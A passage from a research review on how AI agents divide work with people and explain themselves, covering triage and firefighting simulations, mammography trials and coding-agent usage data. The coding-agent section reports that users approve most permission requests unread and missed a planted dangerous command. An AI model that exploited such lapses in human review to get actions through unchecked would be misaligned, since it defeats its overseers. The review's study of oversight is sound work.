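- how much control people felt they had
- how well they knew the situation
- how well they understood the agent
- how often they changed allocations correctly
- how responsible they held themselves and the agent

The final score is the lowest of its five part scores. The score for understanding of the agent was the lowest in 39% of cases, more often than any other.

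Using the lowest part as the control score makes sense if control is only as strong as its weakest element, but the score then misses improvements in the other parts. Suppose a participant scores 0.5 for understanding the agent, 0.6 for changing allocations correctly, and above 0.6 for everything else. If an explanation raised the 0.6 to 0.9, her control score would stay at 0.5. Something similar may have happened in the experiment. Changing allocations correctly was the lowest part in 4% of cases when consequences were added, compared with 16% when nothing was added, but the overall score did not detectably change.

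At the same time, the feeling of control was the lowest part more often, in 24% of cases with consequences against 16% with nothing added. In the questionnaire for this part, people reported whether they felt uncomfortable with some decisions and whether they made decisions they would not want to make in real life. A person who takes over a hard moral decision will probably answer yes to both. If those answers lower her score, the measure lowers the score for the behaviour the explanation was meant to encourage. The flat result for control is therefore weak evidence that the explanations did not affect it.

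The researchers recruited participants from their university and personal contacts. All but about four were under 35, and 67 of the 72 had at least a bachelor's degree. An experienced fire commander might take over more decisions than these participants did, because she is used to the responsibility. She might also benefit less from a list of outcomes she already knows.

### Student projects on wording and length

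Two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology used a similar simulation to vary how an agent presents feature contributions. Pietroianu (2024), in *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, compared a bar chart with a text containing the same information. Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, compared messages that stayed the same with messages that lost detail each time a type of decision recurred. The shortened messages went from several sentences to about one line, on the theory that experienced people need less detail. Each project had 40 participants.

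| Presentation | Capacity trust (0–7) | Satisfaction with explanations (1–5) | Allocations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart, full detail throughout | 5.4 | 3.9 | 6% |
| Text instead of a chart | 5.9 | 4.1 | 8% |
| Chart and message with less and less detail | 5.5 | 3.8 | 3% |

Pietroianu concludes that text can improve trust and supervision, but did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The people who read the text were also already better educated and more inclined to trust technology. Ibanez found no statistically significant differences. She suggests that the fixed messages may already have been clear enough, or that the robot's reliable behaviour mattered more than its messages.

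The table can combine the projects because they appear to share a comparison group. Pietroianu collected the data on the bar chart first, for use in other studies as well, and the averages match those of Ibanez's fixed messages almost exactly, except for moral trust, which is 5.05 in one thesis and 5.32 in the other. Counting a single participant's missing answers as zero would produce that gap, and Pietroianu reports a minimum of zero. If that happened, the advantage of text on moral trust shrinks from about 0.7 points to 0.4.

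With about 20 people per group, these projects are useful for planning larger experiments, but not for choosing between a chart and a text. People changed half as many allocations when the messages were less detailed. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it deserves a proper test. If it is real, it would matter which allocations people stopped changing.

### Who should assign the cases

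In all of these simulations, an agent makes the first proposal about who decides. People could instead choose which cases to delegate to the AI. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, compared the two arrangements on classification tasks that the AI did better than people. The team outperformed the AI alone when the AI delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated cases to the AI.

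*Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, the abstract of a talk on such experiments, attributes the failure to people's poor judgment of their own ability. Perfect delegation by people would have outperformed every other arrangement. But even those who tried hard to delegate well kept the wrong images for themselves, because the images they found difficult were often not the ones they got wrong.

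When the doctor uses her right to reallocate because she expects to do better than the agent, she relies on the same estimate of her own accuracy, which these results suggest may be poor. An explanation that covered only the patient and the agent would not correct that estimate. This objection is weaker when she takes over for moral reasons, because then she is claiming responsibility for the decision, whether or not she is more accurate.

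People may also be content to let an agent do the allocating. Verhagen and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Gombolay and colleagues on teams of people and robots, in which people preferred allocations made by the agent to those they made themselves or shared in making. This is compatible with the preference for the cautious firefighting agent, since a person can want to make many of the decisions without wanting to allocate them. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that the preference for allocation by the agent might change for moral decisions, and they recommend comparing their agents with a team in which people make all the allocations.

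### Telling people that a model handed over a case

Methods for learning when to defer usually assume that people decide equally well whether or not they know a model has passed them the case. Researchers train and test these methods on answers people gave without AI involved. Two experiments tested this assumption and reached different results.

For *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues recruited 196 people online to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bears and boats. For each picture, an AI estimated its own confidence and that of a typical person, and delegated the picture if the person's was higher. Two groups classified delegated pictures, but only one knew that an AI had chosen them. A control group classified a random selection.

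Both groups with delegated pictures were more accurate and more satisfied with the task than the control group. Together with the AI, they also outperformed people working alone and the AI working alone. Knowing about the delegation made no detectable difference to accuracy or satisfaction. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that the gains came from which pictures people received. The AI had passed on those that people were good at, which increased their belief in their own ability, and this belief explained the better performance and satisfaction.

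This is encouraging for teams in which the agent knows what its partner does well. In medicine, however, the usual proposal is for the AI to handle the simple cases and leave the complex ones to the doctor. A day of only difficult patients might lower the doctor's confidence instead of raising it. The participants who knew about the delegation learned only that it had happened, so the experiment does not test whether giving a reason would have helped.

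Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that a message about deferral can change how well people decide. Participants judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal, which is hard when the animal is camouflaged or on the horizon. A model gave each photograph a score from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal, and deferred to a person when the score fell within a certain band. The researchers chose the band that gave the highest accuracy on past data without deferring too many photographs.

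Each participant then judged 80 photographs, all of which the model had deferred, although participants did not know that. The photographs came with four kinds of message, 20 of each:

- no message
- a note that the model had deferred
- the model's prediction
- both the note and the prediction

People were significantly more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction.

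Bondi and colleagues draw on research showing that people can give a task more attention when it demands more. A note that the model has deferred may signal that the photograph needs a closer look. This could also explain why the results differed from those of Hemmer and colleagues. In the Serengeti task, only some photographs carried the note, whereas in the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, every picture a person saw had been delegated, so knowing about the delegation did not single out any picture.

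The predictions did harm partly because of how the researchers chose the photographs. They included equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so following the model was no better than chance. But the model had been right on 90% of the examples in the practice round, so participants had learned to trust it. In ordinary use, predictions on deferred cases might be somewhat better than chance, and showing them might do less harm.

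If an agent hands over a case because its own answer is unreliable, showing that answer can lead the person to repeat its mistake. An agent that is unsure about a patient should therefore tell the doctor that it is leaving the decision to her because it is unsure, and withhold its best guess until she has formed a view. This conflicts with the usual preference for transparency, and some doctors would want to see the guess anyway.

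Better messages can improve accuracy only on the cases that the model defers. On the data used to choose the band, the model was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%, and the researchers chose to defer 1% of photographs. If a note made people 10 percentage points more accurate on those photographs, the whole system's accuracy would rise by 0.1 percentage points. That gain is worth having when the deferred cases matter most.

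### Showing who is likelier to be right

Since people misjudge their own ability, an agent could estimate it for them. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) did this for a task in which people predicted from someone's job and background whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People made every decision themselves, with a recommendation from an AI, so this was not strictly allocation. But the information concerned who should be trusted with each case, and an explanation based on relative competence has to convey the same thing.

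In this method, a person first makes predictions for a small number of cases. The program fits a decision tree to the answers and turns it into rules that describe how the person seems to decide. The person then corrects any rules that look wrong. For each new case, the program finds similar cases with known answers and applies the rules to them. It then calculates how often the person would have been right, giving more weight to the most similar cases.

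Comparing estimates of the AI's and the person's chances of being right can lead to different advice than considering the AI's confidence alone. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the person has a 55% chance. A display that shows only the AI's confidence encourages her to overrule it because its confidence is low, although she would probably do worse. If the AI has an 80% chance and she has a 90% chance, the same display encourages her to follow the AI when she should rely on herself.

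Ma and colleagues tested three ways of using the estimates in a study of 293 people. One displayed how likely the person and the AI each were to be right. The other two adapted the workflow or the recommendation so that people leaned towards the AI's answer when it was likelier to be right and thought for themselves when they were likelier to be right. Compared with designs that used only the AI's confidence, all three led people to rely on the AI more appropriately, especially when its recommendation was wrong, and improved the team's performance. Most ratings of how people experienced the task did not differ.

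A person can also check this estimate more easily than one hidden inside a trained model, because it rests on rules that she has read and corrected. But it requires similar cases with known right answers. A hospital might have those for diagnoses, but not for deciding which of two patients gets the last bed.

The adaptive designs may improve a person's decisions while steering her without her knowledge, a problem that accuracy does not measure. Ma and colleagues deliberately use anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, to increase reliance on the AI where it is stronger. If meaningful human control requires that people understand what influences their decisions, displaying the two likelihoods is the better design, because the person can see the estimate of her own ability and reject it.

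## Simulations with professionals in triage and firefighting

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers or students. Professionals know the work and are used to the responsibility, so they might use an agent's explanations differently. Van der Waa and colleagues tested this in November 2020 with seven Dutch health professionals, using the triage simulation that the example of the doctor and the single bed comes from. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals.

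Each professional triaged 16 patients alone, then 16 more in each of the three team designs: advice, dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy. One professional missed the dynamic task allocation round because of technical problems. The professionals thought aloud while they worked, and a researcher interviewed them about each design, using short questionnaires to start the conversation. Patients got worse while they waited, including while the professionals were reading. The professionals rated the realism of the task and of its pressures at about 76 out of 100, though two found the pace too fast.

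### Explained advice

The professionals took the agent's advice as confirmation when it matched what they already thought, and many of them changed their decision when it did not. They assumed the advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one commented that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, the agent had learned from ten lay people.

One participant ignored the explanations for the same reason, since he saw no need to check the reasoning of an agent that he thought represented other doctors. Reading them might not have corrected his mistake, because a list of feature contributions does not show whose decisions the agent learned from. Telling him that it learned from the ten lay people might have done more to make him cautious.

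*Do as AI say* (2021) reports that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or from another person. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it.

The professionals in the triage simulation said they had too little time to judge the explanations properly, and one complained that "all that text took too much time to read". The group still rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.38 out of 5, slightly above neutral.

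Participants did use the agent's estimates of a patient's chance of survival with each form of care, and said these helped them cope with the time pressure. Five people missed the estimates when the next round left them out. They had taken the estimates for an explanation of the agent's reasoning, although the researchers had not presented them as one. This was another misunderstanding, because the agent based its advice on the lay people's choices and not on the chance of survival.

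### Explained allocation

The professionals found the work faster when the agent proposed who should decide about each patient, and they could concentrate on their own patients. Everyone liked being able to overrule the agent and said it added to their sense of control.

They did not always use this power carefully. Two people said reading the explanations took too long, so they left patients with the agent without checking its reasons. Another left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner, which may have been sensible even if the agent was not the best one to decide.

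All of them said they trusted the agent with its patients. They felt they understood how it divided the work, and they knew it used the priorities they had stated in a questionnaire.

Five people nevertheless found it hard to keep an overview, because they felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. The agent could fill an intensive-care bed that one of their own patients needed. Two others relied on the agent and felt they had more time. These counts are approximate, since they add up to seven and only six people completed the round. The explanations covered one patient at a time, but the difficulty came from how decisions about different patients affected each other. A warning that the agent was about to use the last bed would have addressed this difficulty more directly.

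On average, the professionals rated how responsible they felt for the patients at 4.58 out of 5 with advice and 4.16 with allocation. The group was so small that two or three people lowering their rating by one point would produce this difference.

Four people said they had not used the explanations much in this round. But when the interviewer asked whether the explanations were important, everyone said yes, and one added that working without them would have been very unpleasant.

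### Supervised autonomy

In the last round, the agent made every decision and the professionals could only watch. They were all uncomfortable with this, mainly because they could not overrule the agent. They did not feel responsible for its decisions, and one did not feel part of a team.

Two of the seven people seldom read the explanations, and one said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Of the other five, two read explanations only when they disagreed with a decision, and three read some out of general curiosity. These five rated the explanations 3.67 out of 5 for helping them understand causes. But all seven felt they learned more from watching what the agent did than from reading its explanations.

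The session ended after this round, so nobody could revise their instructions to the agent. The study therefore could not show whether the explanations would have improved the agent's later decisions.

### Why people valued explanations they seldom read

Van der Waa and colleagues attribute the low use of explanations mainly to time pressure, but they also suspect that the professionals trusted the agents too much. If so, explanations meant to correct excessive trust would have difficulty doing so, because people who trust an agent too much see no reason to read them.

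It is also possible that the professionals used the explanations sensibly. They most often asked for one when the agent's choice conflicted with their own. A doctor who opens only one explanation in a shift, and catches a serious mistake with it, has good reason to call explanations important.

This strategy works only if she has her own opinion to compare with the agent's. She usually has one when she receives advice, because she still has to decide about the patient. Under dynamic task allocation, she may barely look at the patients the agent keeps, so she is unlikely to ask for the explanation that might reveal a mistake.

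A less favourable interpretation is that the professionals judged the explanations under easier conditions, because they saw screenshots after the round, when no patients were waiting and they could read without time pressure. People may also be polite about a feature when its designers ask about it. The ratings of 3.38 and 3.67 suggest mild approval rather than strong demand.

The interviews cannot show which interpretation is right. To find out, researchers would need to record which explanations people opened, whether they had already disagreed with the agent, and whether they then changed anything. Without such data, a professional's statement that explanations are important is poor evidence that she will read them at work.

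### What seven interviews can show

Van der Waa and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. It is good evidence that professionals can ignore explanations under pressure, but it cannot show how common this is. Some of the simple counts are also uncertain, because the paper reports in different places that three, five or all seven participants preferred the advice design.

Everyone also went through the rounds in the same order. Most had triaged 48 patients by the time they reached the autonomous agent, so they were more practised and perhaps more tired. Any difference between the designs could come partly from this order. Thinking aloud also takes attention and may have left the professionals less time to read than in ordinary work.

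The main limitation is that the agents gave explanations in every round, so the study cannot show what the explanations changed. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) compared AI advice with and without explanations. Its 32 physicians estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their charts, then received an estimate from one of two AI systems, only one of which explained its reasons. In an equivalent test of allocation, an agent that explains its proposal and one that doesn't would propose the same division of patients.

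### A larger comparison of the team designs

Van den Bosch and colleagues ran a similar triage simulation in February 2021 with 21 people who had no medical background. Participants again worked alone first, but then tried the three team designs in random order, which makes the designs easier to compare than in the earlier study.

The participants had to follow a simplified version of the official Dutch triage guidelines. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience had judged in advance which placements complied with them. A model of the patients' health determined how many survived for one simulated day.

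| Measure | Working alone | With advice | Dividing the patients | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with guidelines | Lowest | Second highest | Highest | No clear difference from working alone |
| Patients who survived | Fewer | Most | Second most | Fewer |
| Felt control | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Moral load | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lowest |

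Only 54% of all placements complied with the guidelines, largely because there were too few beds. Compliance was highest when the person and the agent divided the patients, but judging by the published test statistics, more patients appear to have survived when the agent only gave advice. Higher compliance does not necessarily mean more survivors, because the nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant might send a severely ill but fairly fit patient to the ward, against the guidelines, to save an intensive-care bed for someone in worse condition. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants did this deliberately, though they could not verify it.

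Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement over that round. It cannot explain the differences between the three team designs in the same way.

Participants' ratings of how much control they felt did not differ between the designs, even though they made no decisions in one of them. Van den Bosch and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that people could exercise more control with advice or divided work. Participants' compliance with the guidelines is better evidence for that claim. The questionnaire may also have measured the wrong thing, since one item was about whether the participant's decisions had led to a good distribution of care. As the researchers point out, participants could agree with that item because the agent had distributed the beds well, even if they had no control over the distribution themselves.

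Moral load is the effort of considering and applying moral principles. A lower load may not be an advantage of the autonomous agent, because the questionnaire included a statement about feeling responsible for the patients. A low score may therefore mean that people had stopped feeling responsible, as the professionals said they had in the earlier study.

The experiment did not vary explanations. Its allocation design also differed from the one the professionals had used, in that the participant chose which patients to give to the agent. The agent could return patients with similar scores, and it alerted the participant when a shortage of beds forced it to give someone less care than it otherwise would. The good results for divided work therefore don't show that people benefit when an agent proposes the allocation or explains its proposal.

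The experiment raises doubt about explanations based on a person's stated values. Participants answered short questions about whether age, gender, profession and family situation should matter, but their placements of patients showed no relationship to their answers. This was partly because of the scoring, which ran from −1 to 1 and counted sending a favoured patient home as a violation even if that patient was only mildly ill. Even the autonomous agent, which used each participant's answers in its calculations, scored only −0.14.

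Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame the questions, which they think were too abstract to make people reflect deeply. The professionals in the earlier study had trusted their agent because it followed their answers to a similar questionnaire. If such answers do not capture what people care about, an agent can follow them exactly, truthfully explain that it did, and still make decisions its teammate would reject.

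### Missed decisions in firefighting

For their 2024 article on firefighting robots, Verhagen and colleagues held an online discussion with five researchers from engineering, law, human factors and computer science who had published on meaningful human control. No firefighters took part and nobody worked with a robot, so the article contains expert judgement about control rather than evidence about how professionals behave.

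The five experts mainly discussed cases in which the robot wrongly keeps a morally sensitive decision and the operator does not take it over. All five agreed that if the operator misses the decision because she is overloaded, the system lacks meaningful human control. One argued that she must be able to intervene in time, and another that her responsibility exceeds her capacity. By this standard, the health professionals who had no time to check their agent's allocations lacked meaningful control over those decisions, even though they could have overruled the agent at any moment.

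If the operator missed a decision because she did not realise it was morally sensitive, the experts wanted to know why she had not realised. One argued that she should not be held responsible if she could do nothing about it, and asked whether the designer would then be responsible.

Two of the experts thought that unnecessary takeovers matter little as long as the operator takes over the moral decisions that the robot wrongly keeps. They would judge control by the hit rate, the share of those decisions that she takes over. They cared less about the true discovery rate, the share of her takeovers that were necessary. For example, if a robot wrongly keeps four moral decisions and the operator takes over three of them along with three routine ones, her hit rate is 75% and her true discovery rate is 50%.

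In the triage interviews, professionals who tried to watch every patient reported feeling overloaded, and overload is one cause of missed decisions. An unnecessary takeover early in a mission could therefore lead to a missed decision later, which is a reason to care about both.

Verhagen and colleagues propose testing control in a simulation that stops at random moments to ask the operator what the robot is doing. Researchers would also count her hits and interview her afterwards about anything she missed. They would then score four aspects of control:

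- whether people and the robot exert control during operation
- how involved the operator is
- how well she can understand and interact with the robot
- how well she understands her moral responsibility

No aspect can score higher than the one before it. In their example, an overloaded operator scores 3, 3, 0 and 0, while an inexperienced one scores 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator's scores are lower, but her problem may be easier to fix because her low score for interacting with the robot limits the score after it. She may need the robot to communicate less, whereas the inexperienced operator needs more training. A longer explanation could help the inexperienced operator but hinder the overloaded one, so researchers need to know why people miss decisions before changing the explanations.

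In 2025, Verhagen and colleagues compared explanations of allocations, but they recruited participants through their university and personal contacts, not through a fire service.

### Design lessons and how far researchers have tested them

Several of the health professionals suggested replacing text with visual explanations. Student projects with simulated firefighting robots provide little support for this. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, an undated poster by Negrila, reports no significant change in interaction quality and suggests that visual explanations may have caused information overload. People were already satisfied with the basic version, which left little room for improvement. Pietroianu's comparison of a bar chart with text, if anything, favoured the text. But the professionals had complained about reading time, which ratings of trust and satisfaction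 do not measure. A fair test would record how long people take to read each form and whether they then catch more mistakes.

Van der Waa and colleagues also recommend matching the explanation to the person's role. This is plausible, since a doctor weighing advice has different questions from a doctor reviewing an allocation. But their study did not compare matched explanations with unmatched ones, so the recommendation is based on their analysis of the tasks.

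Another proposal is for the agent to detect when a person is overloaded, from physiological measurements or late responses, and change when and how it explains itself. Neither triage study tested this. It could backfire if the agent postponed its explanations, because a warning about an allocation is useless once the agent has acted on it. Shortening the warning would be safer than delaying it.

The professionals felt in control only when their actions had an immediate effect. Stating their values beforehand did not give them that feeling. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore suggested that agents explain the consequences of a person's instructions when those consequences take time to appear. *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, a Delft master's thesis (Zhang, 2022), tested this idea in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The explanations improved people's awareness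 of the situation, including their ability to predict what would happen next, but did not significantly change how much control they felt.

People with better awareness tended to feel more in control, but this correlation does not show that one caused the other. If meaningful human control depends on understanding, better awareness is worthwhile even when people feel no more in control. Participants had a better impression of counterfactual explanations than of those that described consequences.

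Finally, van der Waa and colleagues want agents to make people feel responsible for all of the team's decisions, but also to keep them from taking on too many themselves. These aims conflict. In the 2025 firefighting experiment, the lists of consequences led people to take over more decisions, perhaps because they felt more responsible. A doctor who already has more patients than she can follow would have less time to check the agent's decisions if she took over more herself.

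## Evidence from systems in use and from surveys

People who use an agent in their work face the consequences of its mistakes, and over months they may get used to it and stop reading what it shows them. Evidence from real use can capture both effects, but none of the studies below varied the explanation while keeping the agent's behaviour the same.

| Setting | What the agent does | What people see | Main comparison |
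|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Assigns scans to one or two radiologists and marks suspicious areas | The marks | Screening with and without AI |
| Making advertisements | Writes text and chooses pictures with a partner | Its messages and edits | An AI partner and a human partner |
| Programming | Acts, asks for permission or asks a question | Its requests, plans and questions | New and experienced users |
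| Survey of everyday tasks | Nothing, since the tasks are hypothetical | A description of the task | Different kinds of task |

### Breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this procedure or one in which an AI first gave each scan a risk score. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the AI allocated the radiologists' time but did not decide any case alone. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the scans, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

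Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found. The table's first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

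| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% difference in interval cancers (82 against 93) could easily be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did so, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. That matters because screening can find cancers that would never have made a woman ill. The expert panel considers this an unlikely explanation, since most of the extra cancers were small but invasive.

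The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, almost entirely because of how the scans were allocated. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader, which works out to 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The saving would have been about the same if the radiologists had ignored every mark on the scans.

The reason radiologists found more cancers is harder to identify. No scan had more readers than under the standard procedure, so additional readings cannot be the reason. The marks may have drawn attention to cancers that radiologists would have overlooked. Knowing that a scan had a high score may have made them look harder, as a note about deferral seemed to do for people judging wildlife photographs. Or they may have read better because they had fewer scans to read. The trial introduced the marks and scores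 and reduced the workload at the same time, and separating their effects would require another group with the same allocation but no marks.

The trial also did not test whether knowing why a scan has one reader or two helps radiologists. The benefit of a good allocation is therefore not evidence that explaining it would help further.

A software update can also change the effect of an allocation rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the AI on past scans from the Norwegian screening programme. The version used in the Swedish trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist sees, from 12.9% to 6.5%. A radiologist who has learned from experience how much to worry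 about a score of 9 would have to relearn this. Neither version gave the top score to more than 45% of the interval cancers, so most of these cancers, which are the hardest to find, would still go to a single reader.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* is a larger study of AI in the German programme, where radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises the results for 463,094 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.7, and called back 37.4 per 1,000 for further tests instead of 38.3. Among the women they called back, 17.9% had cancer, compared with 14.9% without AI.

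The radiologists seem to have become better at choosing which women to call back, which is what appropriate reliance should produce. If the AI had only made them more suspicious, they would have called back more women. However, the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also compared AI support as a whole with no AI, so it cannot show whether any explanation of the advice contributed.

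Breast screening may also be an unusually good case for AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software flags something in an image. The doctor can look at the flagged spot and judge it herself, but there is no such spot to look at when an agent recommends a ward bed.

### Agents as partners in office work

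Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied people who shared a task with an agent instead of taking its advice. They gave 2,234 online workers 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, either with another person or with an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit an advertisement. Participants did not know in advance whether their partner was a person or an agent, though 94.5% of those working with the agent recognised it as an AI.

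The people decided for themselves what to hand over to the agent. On average, the agent wrote 58% of the text, whereas a partner in a human pair writes 50% by definition. People working with the agent made 73% fewer edits themselves and sent 56% more messages, many of them instructions. The 58% is approximate because the researchers credited the agent with any single change of more than ten characters, which could include text a person had pasted in.

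People with an AI partner submitted 50% more advertisements per person than people with a human partner, although human pairs still submitted more in total. Independent raters scored the AI teams' text 0.32 points higher than the human pairs' on a seven-point scale, and their pictures 0.14 points lower. The AI teams' texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. They found no overall difference between AI teams and human pairs in how often people clicked, what a click cost, or how long people spent reading the advertised report.

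Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so the 50% gain does not show how much the agent contributed. In the human pairs, both partners had to confirm each advertisement before it counted. A person working alone would not have needed anyone's agreement and might have been as fast as a person with an agent.

People who left more of the writing to their AI partner got better ratings for their text, but not clearly better ratings for their pictures, and they submitted fewer advertisements. These are correlations, and people who are good at this work may also delegate differently.

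People seem to have decided how much to delegate based on the agent's output. When they praised its work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points within a few minutes. Praise for a human partner had no such effect. This fits the finding from the simulated team tasks that an agent's behaviour strongly affects trust. People could also easily check a headline by reading it, so they had little need for an explanation.

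An explanation might have helped more with the images, where the AI teams did worse. The agent could have proposed a division of work based on relative competence by telling its partner that it was better at text and suggesting that the partner choose the images. Ju and Aral did not build this into the agent or vary its explanations in any other way.

The experiment tested only the advertisements under real conditions. The participants were paid and worked with their partner once, for 40 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how delegation develops over months.

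### Coding agents that act and ask

Coding agents provide evidence over longer periods. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands for programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 to early 2026. During that period, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings to let the agent act without approval. They could also interrupt it at any time.

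| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action went ahead without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The new users had fewer than 50 sessions, and the rate of automatic approval was highest among people with around 750.

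Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, rather than giving up oversight. That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while those who have switched approval off can only interrupt, so they would interrupt more even if they paid the same amount of attention. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic points out. People who disliked the agent probably left long before their 750th session, so the two columns do not describe the same people at different times.

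Users also often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The agent also stops on its own to consult the user. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

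Offering a choice between approaches is close to dynamic task allocation, because the agent leaves the person a decision it could have made itself. The figures measure how often this happens, but not whether the agent hands over the right decisions. Anthropic concedes that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Judging the allocation would also require examining the choices the agent made without asking, which users may never have noticed.

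The data do not show whether the agent told people why it was asking, or whether giving a reason improved their answers. The data also come from one company's product, and the company used its own model to classify the tasks and the reasons for stopping.

How often agents consult people also depends on the default settings. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most requests for approval with an automated check. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This increase cannot show that users came to trust the agent more, because Anthropic changed the setting for them.

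### Why approval rates are hard to interpret

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This could mean that nearly all the requests are fine and users know it, or that users have stopped reading them.

The refusal rate alone cannot show whether users review requests carefully. If 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests should be refused, a careful user who refuses exactly those 30 has the same refusal rate as a careless user who refuses 3% of requests at random.

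| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Good requests approved | 970 | 941 |
| Bad requests approved | 0 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were bad. For the same reason, Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance separately for right and wrong advice.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

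This is good evidence that people can approve requests without reading them, and that a high approval rate does not rule this out. It is weaker evidence of how often programmers do so at work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a bad command could not harm them. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who click quickly, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic published the results to support its automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

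Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. Plans appear less often than permission requests and describe the whole approach, so users may find them easier to engage with. But approval and rejection rates alone do not prove how carefully or how well users judge. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones.

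### What people say they want to delegate

Usage data cover only the people who chose to use an agent and the tasks they chose to give it. Surveys can also cover tasks that people would rather keep. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each participant judged one from every area, which gave 2,601 judgements.

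For each scenario, people said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Their answers ran from none (0) to the entire task (4). The table shows six of the nine areas.

| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do the entire task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
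| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% |

Across all nine areas, people wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%. For mental health, the share who wanted no AI involvement was 31.8%.

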